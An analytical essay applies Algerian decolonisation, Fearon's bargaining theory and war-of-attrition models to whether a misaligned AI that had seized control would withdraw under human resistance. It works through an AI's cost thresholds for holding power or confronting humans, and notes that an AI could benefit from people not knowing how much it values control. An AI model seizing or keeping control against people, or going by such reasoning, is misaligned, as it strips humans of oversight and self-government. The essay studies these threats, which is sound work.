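# Would a misaligned AI give up control if holding it cost too much?

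## Why empires left, and the question this raises about AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. One worry is that such a system might take control of something people now run, such as a network of data centres, an economy or a government, and keep it against their will. People could then resist, which would put some burden on the AI. Could that burden ever become great enough to make the AI give up control? Historians and political scientists have long asked a similar question about governments that hold territory by force. Their work includes case histories, many from the end of the European empires, and a mathematical theory of why opponents fight when they could settle.

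### France in Algeria

France ruled Algeria for 132 years, treated it in law as part of France, and by the 1950s had about a million European settlers there. In November 1954 the National Liberation Front (FLN) began a war for independence. The French army struggled at first, but in 1957 it broke the FLN's network in the city of Algiers. It also sealed the borders with Morocco and Tunisia with electric fences and minefields, and from 1959 General Maurice Challe swept the countryside one sector at a time. Vaïsse, in *De Gaulle and Algeria*, a summary of a historians' symposium, writes that Challe's plan had the FLN's armed wing "on its knees". Guerrillas survived in the countryside, so the victory was never complete, but Leake (2025), in *French ontological security and the Algerian War*, states that France won the war militarily and that the army knew it was winning. Yet in September 1959,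 with Challe's offensive under way, President Charles de Gaulle publicly offered the Algerians self-determination, and in 1962 Algeria became independent.

Historians attribute France's withdrawal from Algeria partly to its cost and partly to the war's effect on French politics. An older French view holds that the empire had become an unsustainable burden on public finances by the eve of decolonisation, a claim that Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues (2024) set out to test. The claim looks weak for the war itself, since French civil and military spending on Algeria peaked at about 2.8 per cent of national output in 1959 and then fell as the economy grew. Merom (2003) argues that democracies lose small wars when a critical minority of citizens will no longer tolerate the brutality or the losses, and the contest moves from the battlefield to public debate. The war caused plenty of such trouble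 in France. Conscripts wrote home about what they had seen, an army revolt in 1958 brought de Gaulle to power, and four generals attempted a coup in April 1961. Leake cites polling from that year in which 69 per cent of French voters expected Algerian independence and 3 per cent did not. Leake argues that the war set two French self-images against each other, the republic of universal rights and the white European nation, and that leaving was the easiest way to keep both. Wall gives most weight to diplomacy, above all to French relations with Washington, NATO and the United Nations.

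### The inference about AI and the reply to it

An AI in France's position would have no voters, no parliament, no conscripts writing home and no generals who might turn on it. If the domestic account is right, the argument goes, nothing else could make a militarily successful occupier leave, so an AI that could maintain its military position would keep control permanently.

The reply is that a decision-maker does not need a parliament to weigh what it would gain against what it would lose. A unitary actor is a decision-maker with one set of goals and no internal factions that can overrule or remove it. Thousands of copies of one AI would qualify if they all pursued the same goals and no group of them could depose the rest. An expected-value maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value by its own goals. Such an agent would not give up something it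 values at 70 for a 60 per cent chance of something it values at 100, because that chance is worth only 60 to it. By the same arithmetic, a unitary AI that maximized expected value would give up control once keeping it was worth less to it than giving it up.

Such an AI could apparently have reached some of the French decision, because several of the reasons for it did not depend on feeling shame about torture. De Gaulle said in private, in remarks that Leake quotes, that keeping Algeria would demand "a ruinous effort", because France would have to guarantee Algerians the same standard of living as the French. In 1953 the average income in Algeria was 22.5 per cent of the average in metropolitan France. He was forecasting what it would cost to stay even after winning, separate from the cost of the war. Vaïsse also describes de Gaulle growing impatient as negotiations dragged on, because he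 wanted to put France back at the forefront of Europe. Economists would call that an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the resources that a campaign ties up. The foreign pressure that Wall stresses would also weigh on an undivided government, because it comes from outside.

Domestic politics also pushed France to stay in Algeria. The settlers and part of the officer corps fought hard to stay. The 1958 revolt began because its leaders thought the government was not committed enough to the war, and the generals of 1961 wanted to overthrow de Gaulle because he was letting Algeria go. An AI without factions would have no anti-war movement, but it would also have no settler lobby or embittered army. Inferring that an AI would not withdraw because it has no domestic audience therefore counts only the pressure to leave. Without domestic politics, some of the pressure to stay also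 disappears, and it is not obvious which pressure was larger.

None of this proves the reply, because France faced the costs and the politics at the same time, and we can't tell from the Algerian case whether the costs alone would have been enough to make it leave. Governments with little internal division make a better test. But the case does show that France had several motives for leaving, and that an actor with no public opinion to worry about could share some of them.

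### Control already held

Withdrawal here means giving up some or all of the control already held, which is a different decision from never seizing it. An AI deciding whether to seize power weighs the risks and likely losses of the attempt against what it might gain. Once it has succeeded, leaving cannot recover those losses. Its decision to stay or leave then depends on the future losses from holding on, the value of continued control, and what it expects to have after leaving. An AI might have been wise, by its own goals, to seize control with little loss and also be wise to abandon it later when resistance grew. It might also regret having seized control but still be right to stay, if the people it had displaced would destroy it as it left.

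Control can usually be given up in parts, although France considered only a few outcomes for Algeria and by 1962 had decided to leave altogether. An AI could hand back a power grid but keep some data centres, or give up one region while holding its neighbours. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI would ever retreat depends on whether "retreat" means giving up all control or only some of it.

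### Fearon's bargaining model

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) provides the standard tool for thinking about partial settlements. Fearon begins by asking why rational opponents ever fight. Both sides lose something in a war, and it ends in some division of whatever they were fighting over. If they had agreed on that division in advance, both would have avoided those losses.

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A settlement gives A a share x and B the rest, 1 − x. If they fight instead, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it otherwise, and each side suffers losses from the fighting, whoever wins. In the AI case, A is the AI and B is the people resisting it. Suppose the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning and each side's losses from fighting are worth 0.1.

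Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the resisters. The AI therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to a fight, and the resisters prefer any settlement that leaves them more than 0.3, which means the AI gets less than 0.7. Every division that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. A split at 0.6, for instance, saves each side the 0.1 it would have lost by fighting. In general, the range runs from A's chance of winning minus A's cost to A's chance of winning plus B's cost, so its width is the sum of the two costs, here 0.2.

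Fighting has a positive expected value for both sides in this example, but Fearon argues that a profitable fight can still be worse than an available deal. Many scholars before him had thought that each side's expected gain was enough to explain war. An AI that started with everything and expected to come out ahead by fighting would still do better to hand over 0.3 or slightly more and keep the rest, as long as the settlement held.

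If the AI's cost of fighting in this example rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the bottom of the range would drop from 0.5 to 0.3, so the AI would accept a worse deal. It would prefer leaving with nothing to fighting only if its cost exceeded 0.6, six times the original figure. If fighting cost the resisters more than 0.4, it would be worth less than nothing to them, so they would have no reason to carry out a threat to fight, and the AI could keep the whole prize.

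Fearon gives two main reasons why two sides might fail to find or trust a deal, even if a range of acceptable deals always exists. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them to get better terms. The other is a commitment problem, where a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. The commitment problem is the obvious worry for an AI that expects people to shut it down once it has given up its defences.

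The result depends on several assumptions, one of which a misaligned AI could violate. Fearon assumes that neither side prefers a gamble on the whole prize to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff. This seems reasonable for most political leaders, who want to keep the territory and power they have, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. It is less clearly reasonable for an AI whose goals are close to all-or-nothing. For example, an AI might value a share x at x squared, so that half of the prize is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. Fighting is still worth 0.5 to this AI, but it now needs a share of about 0.71 to do as well by settling, and the resisters will not offer more than 0.7. There is then no bargaining range, even though both sides are rational and neither has lied. Fearon also assumes that the sides can divide the prize. He treats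 indivisible prizes as a third possible reason for war, but a less convincing one, because opponents can usually compensate each other in some other way.

### Why the sides are unitary, and what counts as a cost

Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor, while acknowledging that real states are not and that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be the more accurate label for the article's subject. The simplification lets Fearon ask whether war would disappear if the people who decided on it also suffered its losses. Fearon thinks wars in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses are important in practice, but they are easy to explain, and explaining them leaves that question open. In *Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, Slantchev (2005) makes a similar case for assuming rationality, arguing that if actors who analyse their situation correctly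 and without anger can still end up at war, better judgement would not be enough to abolish it.

Treating France as a single decision-maker is a simplification, but it may be closer to literally true of an AI with one set of goals. One familiar reason for carrying on with a losing war is that the leader who decides is not among the citizens who suffer. This reason would not apply to such an AI, because it would have no citizens, or at least none whose suffering it had to answer for. The reply to the no-domestic-audience argument still depends on the assumption that a powerful AI would be unitary and would maximize expected value with some consistency.

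Fearon measures each side's "cost" relative to what that side stands to gain, so two states with little to win from each other would have large costs even if neither expected much damage. For an AI, a cost is anything that reduces how far it achieves its own goals. The loss of a data centre matters as much as the work it would have done towards those goals. Human deaths count only if the AI's goals give them weight or it needed those people for something. An AI need not have any counterpart to the grief and shame that did so much to turn French opinion.

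Suppose resisters destroy equipment that an AI values at 10 units. If continued control is worth 100 units to the AI, the loss equals 0.1 of that value, as in the example above. If control is worth 10,000 units, the same loss is only 0.001 of its value, and it barely lowers the least the AI would accept in a settlement.

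## The case that a single calculating actor withdraws

Fearon's model compares a settlement with a single fight that one side wins. An occupier, by contrast, chooses each month whether to stay and bear that month's costs or leave. Modeling this repeated choice gives the strongest form of the reply to the no-domestic-audience argument, because the cost at which the occupier leaves then follows from arithmetic, without any assumption about remorse or public opinion.

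When deciding whether to withdraw, an AI that cares only about results would ignore what it lost in seizing control and anything it has lost since, such as data centres that saboteurs have destroyed. Economists call these losses sunk costs. Human governments, by contrast, often treat past losses as a reason to stay, so that their soldiers will not have died for nothing.

### Deriving the break-even cost

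Suppose an AI controls part of what it wants and people are resisting. At the start of each period it can leave and receive x, the exit value, which is whatever it expects to have by its own goals after withdrawing. If it stays for the period:

- it gains b from the part it controls;
- it pays c to keep hold of that part;
- with probability h the resistance collapses, and the AI receives W, the value of uncontested control from then on;
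- otherwise it faces the same choice next period, and it discounts whatever happens then by a factor δ (with δ = 0.95, a gain of 100 next period is worth 95 now).

Leaving now is worth x. Suppose instead that the AI stays for one more period and then leaves if the resistance has survived. It gets b − c for certain and hW on average from the possible collapse. With probability 1 − h it also gets the exit value one period late, which is worth δx today. The total is

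b − c + hW + δ(1 − h)x.

The AI does better to stay if this total is greater than x. Rearranging gives the condition

c < c* = b + hW − x[1 − δ(1 − h)].

The break-even cost c* is the cost per period above which withdrawing is better for the AI than holding on. The first two terms are the average amount that holding on brings in per period. The last term is the loss from postponing the exit, partly because a later exit is worth less and partly because the AI will never use the exit if the resistance collapses first.

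Comparing only one period ahead is enough, because the situation stays the same as long as the resistance survives. If the AI is right to stay this period, it is right to stay next period too if the resistance survives. Staying until the resistance collapses is worth (b − c + hW) / [1 − δ(1 − h)], which exceeds x under exactly the same condition as in the one-period comparison.

If b = 0, W = 100, h = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the AI gets nothing from partial control and holds on only for a 10 per cent chance each period of winning everything. The term in square brackets is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145.

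| Exit value x | Average gain from one more period | Price of postponing the exit | Break-even cost c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 10 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Whether the AI leaves depends on the value of its exit as well as the damage resisters do. An AI that loses 5 a period to resistance stays if its exit is worth 20 and leaves if its exit is worth 60. To make an AI with an exit value of 20 leave, resisters would have to push its losses above 7.1 a period. If they can't push them beyond 5, the AI will still leave once its exit value rises above about 34.5. With an exit worth 69 or more, it would leave even without losses from resistance, since waiting for the collapse is worth slightly less than that.

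In the top row of the table, an exit value of zero might mean that people destroy the AI as soon as it withdraws. In that case, losing a data centre during the occupation hardly counts towards c, because the AI would also have lost it by leaving. A loss counts towards c only if staying makes the AI worse off, by its own goals, than leaving would. Damage to something that the AI values for its own sake, and that would outlast the AI, would still count.

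### What a long resistance changes

Ignoring sunk costs can prolong a campaign as well as end it. With an exit value of 20 and a cost of 7 a period, the AI in the example stays. After 30 periods without a collapse, its costs total 210, more than twice the value of victory, but by the same rule it should still stay because its prospects are the same as they were at the start.

Past failures to end resistance are evidence about the chance of collapse, even though past losses are sunk. If that chance were 10 per cent a period, resistance would last 30 periods only about 4 per cent of the time, so a sensible AI that still faced resistance after 30 periods would start to suspect that the chance was lower. If it revised h down to 0.05, its break-even cost would fall from 7.1 to about 3, and it would leave. Resisters could therefore bring about a withdrawal just by lasting, without ever increasing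 the damage they do. They also have to decide how long to go on, which makes the contest two-sided, and the rule above leaves out their decision.

A more patient AI will bear a higher cost before it withdraws. Suppose each period is worth 5 under uncontested control and 1 after withdrawal, for ever. With δ = 0.95, control is worth 100 in total and withdrawal 20, as in the example. With δ = 0.99, the totals are 500 and 100, and the break-even cost rises from 7.1 to 39.1.

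Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, finds a similar effect in the decision to seize control in the first place. In that model an AI earns 1 unit of reward per step, and humans may shut it down at each step with probability p. It can also confront them, at a one-off cost C, and confrontation always succeeds and makes it safe for good. If γ is its discount factor, the AI confronts humans only when C is below

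γ/(1 − γ) − 1/[1 − γ(1 − p)].

The first term is the value of a safe future that begins one step late, and the second is the value of continuing under human control until a shutdown. For γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, the threshold is 48.75. An undisturbed future is worth 100 to this AI, so it would hold back only if it stood to lose nearly half that much from confrontation. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, the threshold is only 3.74.

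Saklakov concludes that a capable and far-sighted AI will confront humans unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. But in the same model, a misaligned AI that is certain of victory and indifferent to human welfare can still decline to fight because it would lose too much by fighting. The model can't show whether such an AI would later withdraw, because victory in it is final and leaves no occupation to abandon.

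### What else the AI could be doing

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, lists the resources that go to weapons instead of civilian goods among the costs of war. For an AI, this opportunity cost could easily be larger than the physical damage. Chips that track saboteurs can't also do the research or construction that the AI wanted control for. The same is true of electricity, and of attention if the AI can run only so many copies of itself at once. Delay could be the largest loss if the AI's projects build on one another, because a year's delay to the first holds up all the rest.

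Opportunity cost belongs in either c or x, but it is easy to count it in both. Suppose the campaign ties up a data centre that could produce 3 units a period on another project, and that the AI would get the data centre back whether it won or left. Direct costs are 2 a period, and the exit is worth 20 without the data centre's other work.

One method is to add the lost 3 units to the cost of staying. Then c is 5, which is below 7.1, so the AI stays.

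The other method leaves c at 2 and adds the project's value to what the AI has afterwards. An output of 3 a period forever is worth 60, so x rises from 20 to 80. Victory also frees the data centre, but one period later, so W rises from 100 to 157. The break-even cost is now 15.7 − 11.6 = 4.1. The direct cost of 2 is below that by 2.1, the same margin as before, so the AI stays.

Someone who counted the same data centre twice, as a burden of the occupation and as a benefit of ending it, would compare a cost of 5 with a threshold of 4.1 and wrongly conclude that the AI should leave. This error is tempting for anyone who hopes that an AI would withdraw.

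Goldstein also points out that the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. People who step on ant-hills don't need to bargain with the ants, so Goldstein restricts the analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. The argument for withdrawal needs a similar restriction. If an AI can hold what it has using a negligible fraction of its resources, c is close to zero and only a very good exit would persuade it to leave.

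### Why it might stay on at a loss

So far the cost of resistance has been constant. If it can change, a rational AI may stay even when the current cost is above break-even. Suppose resistance now costs the AI with an exit value of 20 and a break-even cost of 7.1 a total of 8 a period. Next period the cost will settle permanently at either 2 or 14, with equal probability. The average is still 8, but the AI may do better to wait if it can still leave next period for the same exit value, because it can then stay if the cost falls to 2 and leave if it rises to 14.

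But the AI can wait to see whether the cost drops to 2 or rises to 14. If it drops, staying is worth about 55. If it rises, the AI leaves and takes its 20. Next period's prospects are therefore worth about 37.6 on average. Staying one more period to find out is worth 10 − 8 + 0.855 × 37.6, or about 34, which is much better than the 20 it would get by leaving now. The extra value of keeping a choice open is called option value. This AI would accept a cost of about 22 for that one period to learn which way the cost will go.

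Firms seem to behave like this. Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that they absorb operating losses for long periods, and that prices can fall well below average variable cost without driving them out. His explanation is that waiting brings information, so "a great deal of inertia is optimal" when the future is uncertain. Resisters who had pushed an AI's costs above its break-even point might therefore see no reaction for some time and wrongly conclude that it did not care about costs.

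The option value of keeping control depends on how hard control would be to regain. If the AI could retake control next month with no effort or loss, it would leave today and return if holding control became easier. If the population would rebuild its defences in the meantime, returning would be harder, which gives the AI a reason to hold on for now. The AI should be readier to hand back a region if it kept the means to retake it, because it would be giving up less, although the people of that region would also be getting less. The value of waiting also depends on how much the AI could learn by waiting, so an AI that was very good at forecasting would have less reason to wait than a government that was guessing.

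Being able to withdraw later also affects the decision to enter in the first place. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, a paper on how firms choose their capacity, shows that the option to disinvest generally raises the incentive to invest. By analogy, an AI that expected to be able to withdraw without losing much would risk less by trying to seize control.

Uncertainty about the future doesn't necessarily make an AI hold on longer than the simple rule implies. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) studies a firm whose research project might succeed at any time, by chance. The firm may abandon the project quickly as profitability declines, sometimes even while expected profits are still positive. An AI waiting for resistance to collapse resembles this firm in one important way, since its prize also arrives at random.

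### No leader has to save face

Human leaders often have a personal reason to continue a war that their country would be better off ending. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, calls leaders culpable if they were in power when the war began, or if they took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Domestic audiences are willing to punish such leaders for losing. Prorok argues that culpable leaders in civil wars therefore "gamble for resurrection", prolonging a losing war in the hope that their prospects will improve, because accepting defeat would ruin them anyway.

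Suppose withdrawal is worth 20 to a country but nothing to its leader, who will lose office and perhaps go to prison. Under the stopping rule, the country should leave once the war costs more than 7.1 a period, but the leader holds on until it costs 10. Between those two figures, the war continues only because the leader gains nothing from withdrawing. A unitary AI has no such leader, so it would leave at 7.1.

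In *Will Putin's War in Ukraine Continue Without Him?*, Cochran (2022) studied 85 leaders involved in costly, protracted foreign interventions. Of those who had started the war, 86 per cent kept fighting until they left office or achieved something they could reasonably present as a win. Responsibility for starting the war doesn't fully explain this, because 66 per cent of the leaders who inherited a war also did not end it short of victory. Cochran argues that successors face other kinds of blame, since opponents can accuse them of running the war badly, abandoning a war that the army could still have won, or accepting a shameful peace. Some new leaders escalated wars that they privately thought were pointless.

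All of these accusations need an audience, so none of them would stop an AI without one from withdrawing. But the percentages probably overstate the effect. Some of those leaders must have stayed because they thought the war was still worth its cost, and an AI with their goals and information would have stayed too. Cochran acknowledges that such cases are difficult to separate across the whole sample. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) conclude that leaders do not necessarily need to keep fighting to avoid punishment at home, since they can concede defeat and replace ministers.

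Removing audiences takes away one well-documented reason why wars go on too long, but it does not guarantee an earlier exit, since audiences also push governments out of wars. An AI might still worry that a retreat would encourage other opponents. That would be a real loss by its own goals and would lower the exit value.

### From coherence to quitting

All of this assumes that the AI maximizes expected value. Many writers on AI safety have concluded that advanced systems would, based on what they call coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. These writers reason that a sufficiently advanced AI would avoid such blunders and so would be coherent. The claim that a coherent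 AI would quit a losing campaign is a further inference.

That last step doesn't follow. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. An AI that fought until all its hardware was destroyed could therefore be coherent. In a reply to this line of criticism, AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards pursuing goals. Even if that is right, the arguments don't determine which goals the AI pursues or how much it values achieving them. In the example with an exit value of 20, an AI that values victory at 100 leaves when the cost passes 7.1, while one that values victory at 1,000 leaves when the cost passes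 97.1, and neither is making a mistake. For any finite W, a coherent AI withdraws at some cost, but its coherence doesn't determine whether resisters can impose that cost.

Whether an AI would withdraw depends heavily on the type of goal it has. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended ones, such as maximizing pleasure, which have no limits in space or time. They think developers have strong incentives to build AI systems with open-ended goals, and extreme amounts of power are useful for many of those. They also consider the objection that an AI might lose more than it gained by disempowering humanity. They reply that the benefits would be very high and that a sufficiently superior AI would lose little because it would find the task easy. The second point has turned out to be false for an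 AI that is already struggling to keep control, but the first still applies, and it is the more serious problem for the case for withdrawal.

There is also some doubt about whether advanced AI must be coherent. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that the theorems people usually cite do not establish this. Mainly, they do not establish completeness, the requirement that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent might instead have a preferential gap, where it prefers neither option and would still prefer neither if one were slightly improved. In the essay's example, an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. If it were truly indifferent, the dollar would make it prefer the egg.

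An AI with this kind of gap between keeping control and giving it up would have a range of costs over which it might do either, rather than a single break-even cost. Raising the cost from 7 to 8 might not change its choice.

Such an agent can avoid dominated strategies by never choosing an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. Suppose the AI rejects a safe exit, and the resisters later offer a slightly worse one. If it has no preference between fighting on and either offer, this policy rules out accepting the second. Its past losses would still be irrelevant, but having turned down an early offer could make it harder to withdraw later.

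An AI's behaviour might instead come from many competing rules of thumb that it learned in training, with no overall goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that such a system could still be sensitive to the usefulness of power, and that any AI that counts as AGI (artificial general intelligence) would be able to plan. If so, it would presumably also be sensitive to the drawbacks of holding power, which supports the case for withdrawal. But training might also have rewarded persistence on difficult tasks, and an AI that had learned never to abandon a task could keep control even after the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

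## How a contest of endurance ends between two rational sides

The break-even calculation left out the resisters' decision about when to stop, which depends partly on how soon they expect the AI to leave. The AI's decision also depends on how soon it expects them to stop, so the problem becomes a game.

### The war of attrition

The standard model of this game is the war of attrition, in which both sides use up resources for as long as they continue, and the first to quit loses the prize. Maynard Smith (1974) developed it in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* to explain contests in which two animals display at each other, without physical contact, until one gives way. A long display wastes the winner's time and energy as much as the loser's.

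No fixed length of display can be stable. If every animal gave up after exactly ten minutes, one that held on for eleven would always win, so displays would get longer. But an animal with an even chance of winning gains half the value of the prize on average, so once the losses from displaying exceeded that, an animal that left immediately would do better than the rest. Maynard Smith showed that in the stable pattern animals quit at random times, with the same chance of quitting in the next minute however long the display has lasted.

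Suppose the prize is worth V to each side, and each side loses c for every month it holds on. A side will leave its decision to chance only if holding on for another month is worth exactly as much as quitting now. The monthly loss, c, must therefore equal V times the chance that the other side quits that month. So each side quits at a rate of c/V a month, and would wait V/c months on average before quitting.

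With V = 100 and c = 5, each side quits at a rate of 5 per cent a month and would hold out for 20 months on average. The contest ends when either side quits, so it lasts only 10 months on average, though about one in seven is still going after 20. On average, each side uses up 50 for an even chance of winning 100, so neither expects to gain anything, and together they use up the full value of the prize.

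Maynard Smith explains that V measures only the difference between winning and losing, so an animal can gain nothing on average from competing for food without starving. A bird that loses one territory, for example, can usually find another. *Wars of Attrition*, a set of lecture notes by Levin (2004), makes this explicit by defining the prize as the value of winning minus the value of conceding. What a side loses each month includes the loss from conceding later. For an AI, the value of conceding is its exit value, so the single-actor stopping rule still applies, except that the resisters now choose the chance of collapse. If victory is worth 100, raising the exit value from 20 to 60 cuts the prize from 80 to 40 and increases the loss from each month of delay.

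In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026), a disaster that ruins both sides may strike while both hold on, and the risk acts like a discount on everything that comes later. That gives a side with a good exit more reason to withdraw sooner. An AI that expected nothing after withdrawal would lack this reason, because it would have no good exit to lose.

One side may also leave at once, instead of quitting at a random time, because it expects the other never to leave. The other side then wins without having to endure a long contest. Levin notes that this wastes nothing, but when the stakes are equal, nothing in the model determines which side leaves. Maynard Smith found that a convention can settle this. If holders of a territory always stay and newcomers always retreat, no animal gains by behaving differently, even if holders are no stronger. The opposite convention is just as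 stable. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, suggest that competition between humans and AI could produce conventions for sharing resources. It is hard to guess which convention would apply to a power grid occupied by an AI, because the AI is the current holder but the people who built the grid could reasonably regard it as the newcomer.

A known limit on one side's endurance also ends the contest at the start. Suppose both sides know that the resisters' supplies will run out in month 20 and that the AI can last longer. Nobody would expect the AI to quit in month 19, so the resisters have no reason to fight through that month. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month. Levin concludes that a player who is certain to drop out at a known date should drop out at the beginning. Resisters with limited supplies would therefore do well to keep the amount secret.

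### When the stakes are unequal

An AI and the people it has displaced would probably value control differently. In Levin's example, the prize is worth 10 to one side and 5 to the other, and each period of holding on reduces each side's payoff by 1. If the AI is the side that values the prize at 10, then in the equilibrium with random quitting it quits at a rate of 20 per cent a period and the people quit at 10 per cent, so the AI loses two times out of three.

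The AI quits sooner because each side's quitting rate has to keep the other side willing to fight. If each side loses 1 a period by fighting, resisters with 5 to win will stay only if the AI quits at a rate of 20 per cent a period. The AI has 10 to win, so it will stay if the resisters quit at 10 per cent. If the prize were worth 1,000 to the AI, the AI would still quit at 20 per cent, but the resisters' rate would fall to 0.1 per cent and the AI would quit first more than 99 times out of 100.

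That result is not reassuring. Levin calls it strange and suggests that it may be more realistic for the side with less at stake to drop out immediately. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2019) shows that random quitting disappears if the payoffs during the fight vary randomly and the two sides would get different payoffs from leaving. Both conditions seem likely to hold between humans and an AI.

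The usual way to narrow down the possible equilibria is to add a small chance that a side will never quit. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, imagine an animal that sometimes becomes enraged and fights to the death. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson, in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, show that adding a similar "irrational" strategy can leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker player concedes immediately.

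Levin's formula shows how strong the effect is when the stakes are still 10 for the AI and 5 for the resisters, and each side has a 1 per cent chance of being the kind that never quits. The longer a side lasts, the more likely it is to be that kind. The AI quits at a rate of 20 per cent a period, so if it were ever going to quit, it would have done so by about period 23. The resisters quit at 10 per cent a period, so they would take until about period 46. But resisters still there in period 23 would know that the AI will never leave, and they would have no reason to stay. For the two dates to coincide, the resisters must give up immediately with a probability of 90 per cent. If the chance of a never-quitter is 1 in 10,000 on each side, that probability rises to 99 per cent.

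If both sides are equally likely never to quit, the side with more at stake usually wins at once, which favours an AI that values control highly. But suppose the AI has twice as much at stake as the resisters and a 1 per cent chance of never quitting. If the resisters' chance is 10 per cent, their greater likelihood of never quitting offsets the AI's higher stakes, and neither side yields at the start. If their chance is 30 per cent, the AI yields immediately with a probability of 89 per cent. A human movement could plausibly contain more people who would never quit than a calculating AI would contain copies that would never quit. Whether an AI could acquire a reputation for never yielding is a separate question.

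So far each side has known what the prize is worth to the other. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) instead assumes that each side knows only its own valuation. As the chance that a side will never quit shrinks towards zero, the side that looks weaker beforehand almost always leaves at once, even if it actually values the prize more. That chance must be very small for the exit to be instant, and when it is larger the exit is rapid but not immediate.

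In Myatt's (2025) *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, a player's ranking depends on how much weight its opponent gives to the possibility that the player values the prize extremely highly. The paper finds that greater uncertainty about a player therefore tends to make that player stronger. An AI whose goals nobody understood could benefit. People who thought it probably valued control at 50, but could not rule out 5,000, might give up sooner than people who knew the figure was 50.

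People might also be unable to name a maximum for how much the AI values control. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) proves that adding players who never quit yields a unique prediction only if there is an upper limit on how much a player could value winning. Without that limit, many outcomes remain possible, including some in which the AI is the timid side. The theory may therefore not identify a winner when the AI has open-ended goals.

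### What fighting reveals

When valuations are private, neither side needs to toss a coin. Each can simply hold on for longer the more it values the prize, and its opponent, who doesn't know the valuation, still can't predict when it will quit. Suppose each side's valuation could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood, and holding on costs 5 a month. In the symmetric equilibrium that Nalebuff and Riley describe, a side with valuation v quits after

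T(v) = (1/5) × [100 ln(100/(100 − v)) − v] months.

A side that values the prize at 50 quits after about 4 months, one that values it at 90 after 28, and one that values it at 99 after 72. The side that values it at 90 is prepared to spend 140 in total, more than the prize is worth to it, because it ignores sunk costs. If a side has lasted 28 months, its opponent can infer that it values the prize at more than 90.

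A side's visible effort may not show how long it will hold out. Maynard Smith argued that an animal should display with constant intensity and give no sign of when it will stop, because a rival that knew it would stop soon would just outwait it. He cited a study of Siamese fighting fish that found no consistent difference between eventual winners and losers until close to the end. By the same logic, an AI might look just as active the day before it withdraws as it did earlier.

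War also has battles, whose results are hard to fake. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, criticized many earlier models for assuming that bargaining stops when war begins, or for not explaining where the two sides' expectations of the outcome come from. In Wagner's account, bargaining continues through fighting, which supplies information that talks alone can't.

An example in the style of Fearon's bargaining model shows how this can end a war. Suppose a fight to the finish would cost each side 0.1 of the prize. The AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, but the resisters put its chance at 40 per cent. The AI then wants at least 0.7 of the prize and the resisters will concede at most 0.5, so they can't make a deal. After some months of fighting, the AI has lowered its estimate to 65 per cent and the resisters have raised their estimate of the AI's chance to 55 per cent. Now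 the AI will accept 0.55 and the resisters will concede up to 0.65. They still disagree about the odds, but a deal only requires them to disagree by less than the combined cost of fighting on, and neither side has to believe it is losing.

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, builds a fuller model with the same implication. Two sides fight a series of battles over military objectives and exchange offers between battles. One side is unsure how likely it is to win each battle. It learns from the results and from the other side's offers. Once the two sides' expectations are close enough, they have nothing more to learn from fighting, so they settle. A weak side can gain from a short war if its opponent overestimates it. Slantchev contrasts this with Filson and Werner's 2002 model, in which each battle uses up limited resources and only the uninformed side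 makes offers. Filson and Werner (2007), in *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, acknowledge that their earlier work covered only simple environments.

Slantchev (2006) corrects an error in the proof in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*. The proposed equilibrium, in which offers reveal strength after just enough delay, may not exist if the players are very patient, because a weak side that doesn't mind waiting can copy a strong side's unreasonable demands. This makes the result hard to apply to AI, since a far-sighted AI could be extremely patient. Its opponents would then learn little from its offers and would have to judge its strength from how the conflict went.

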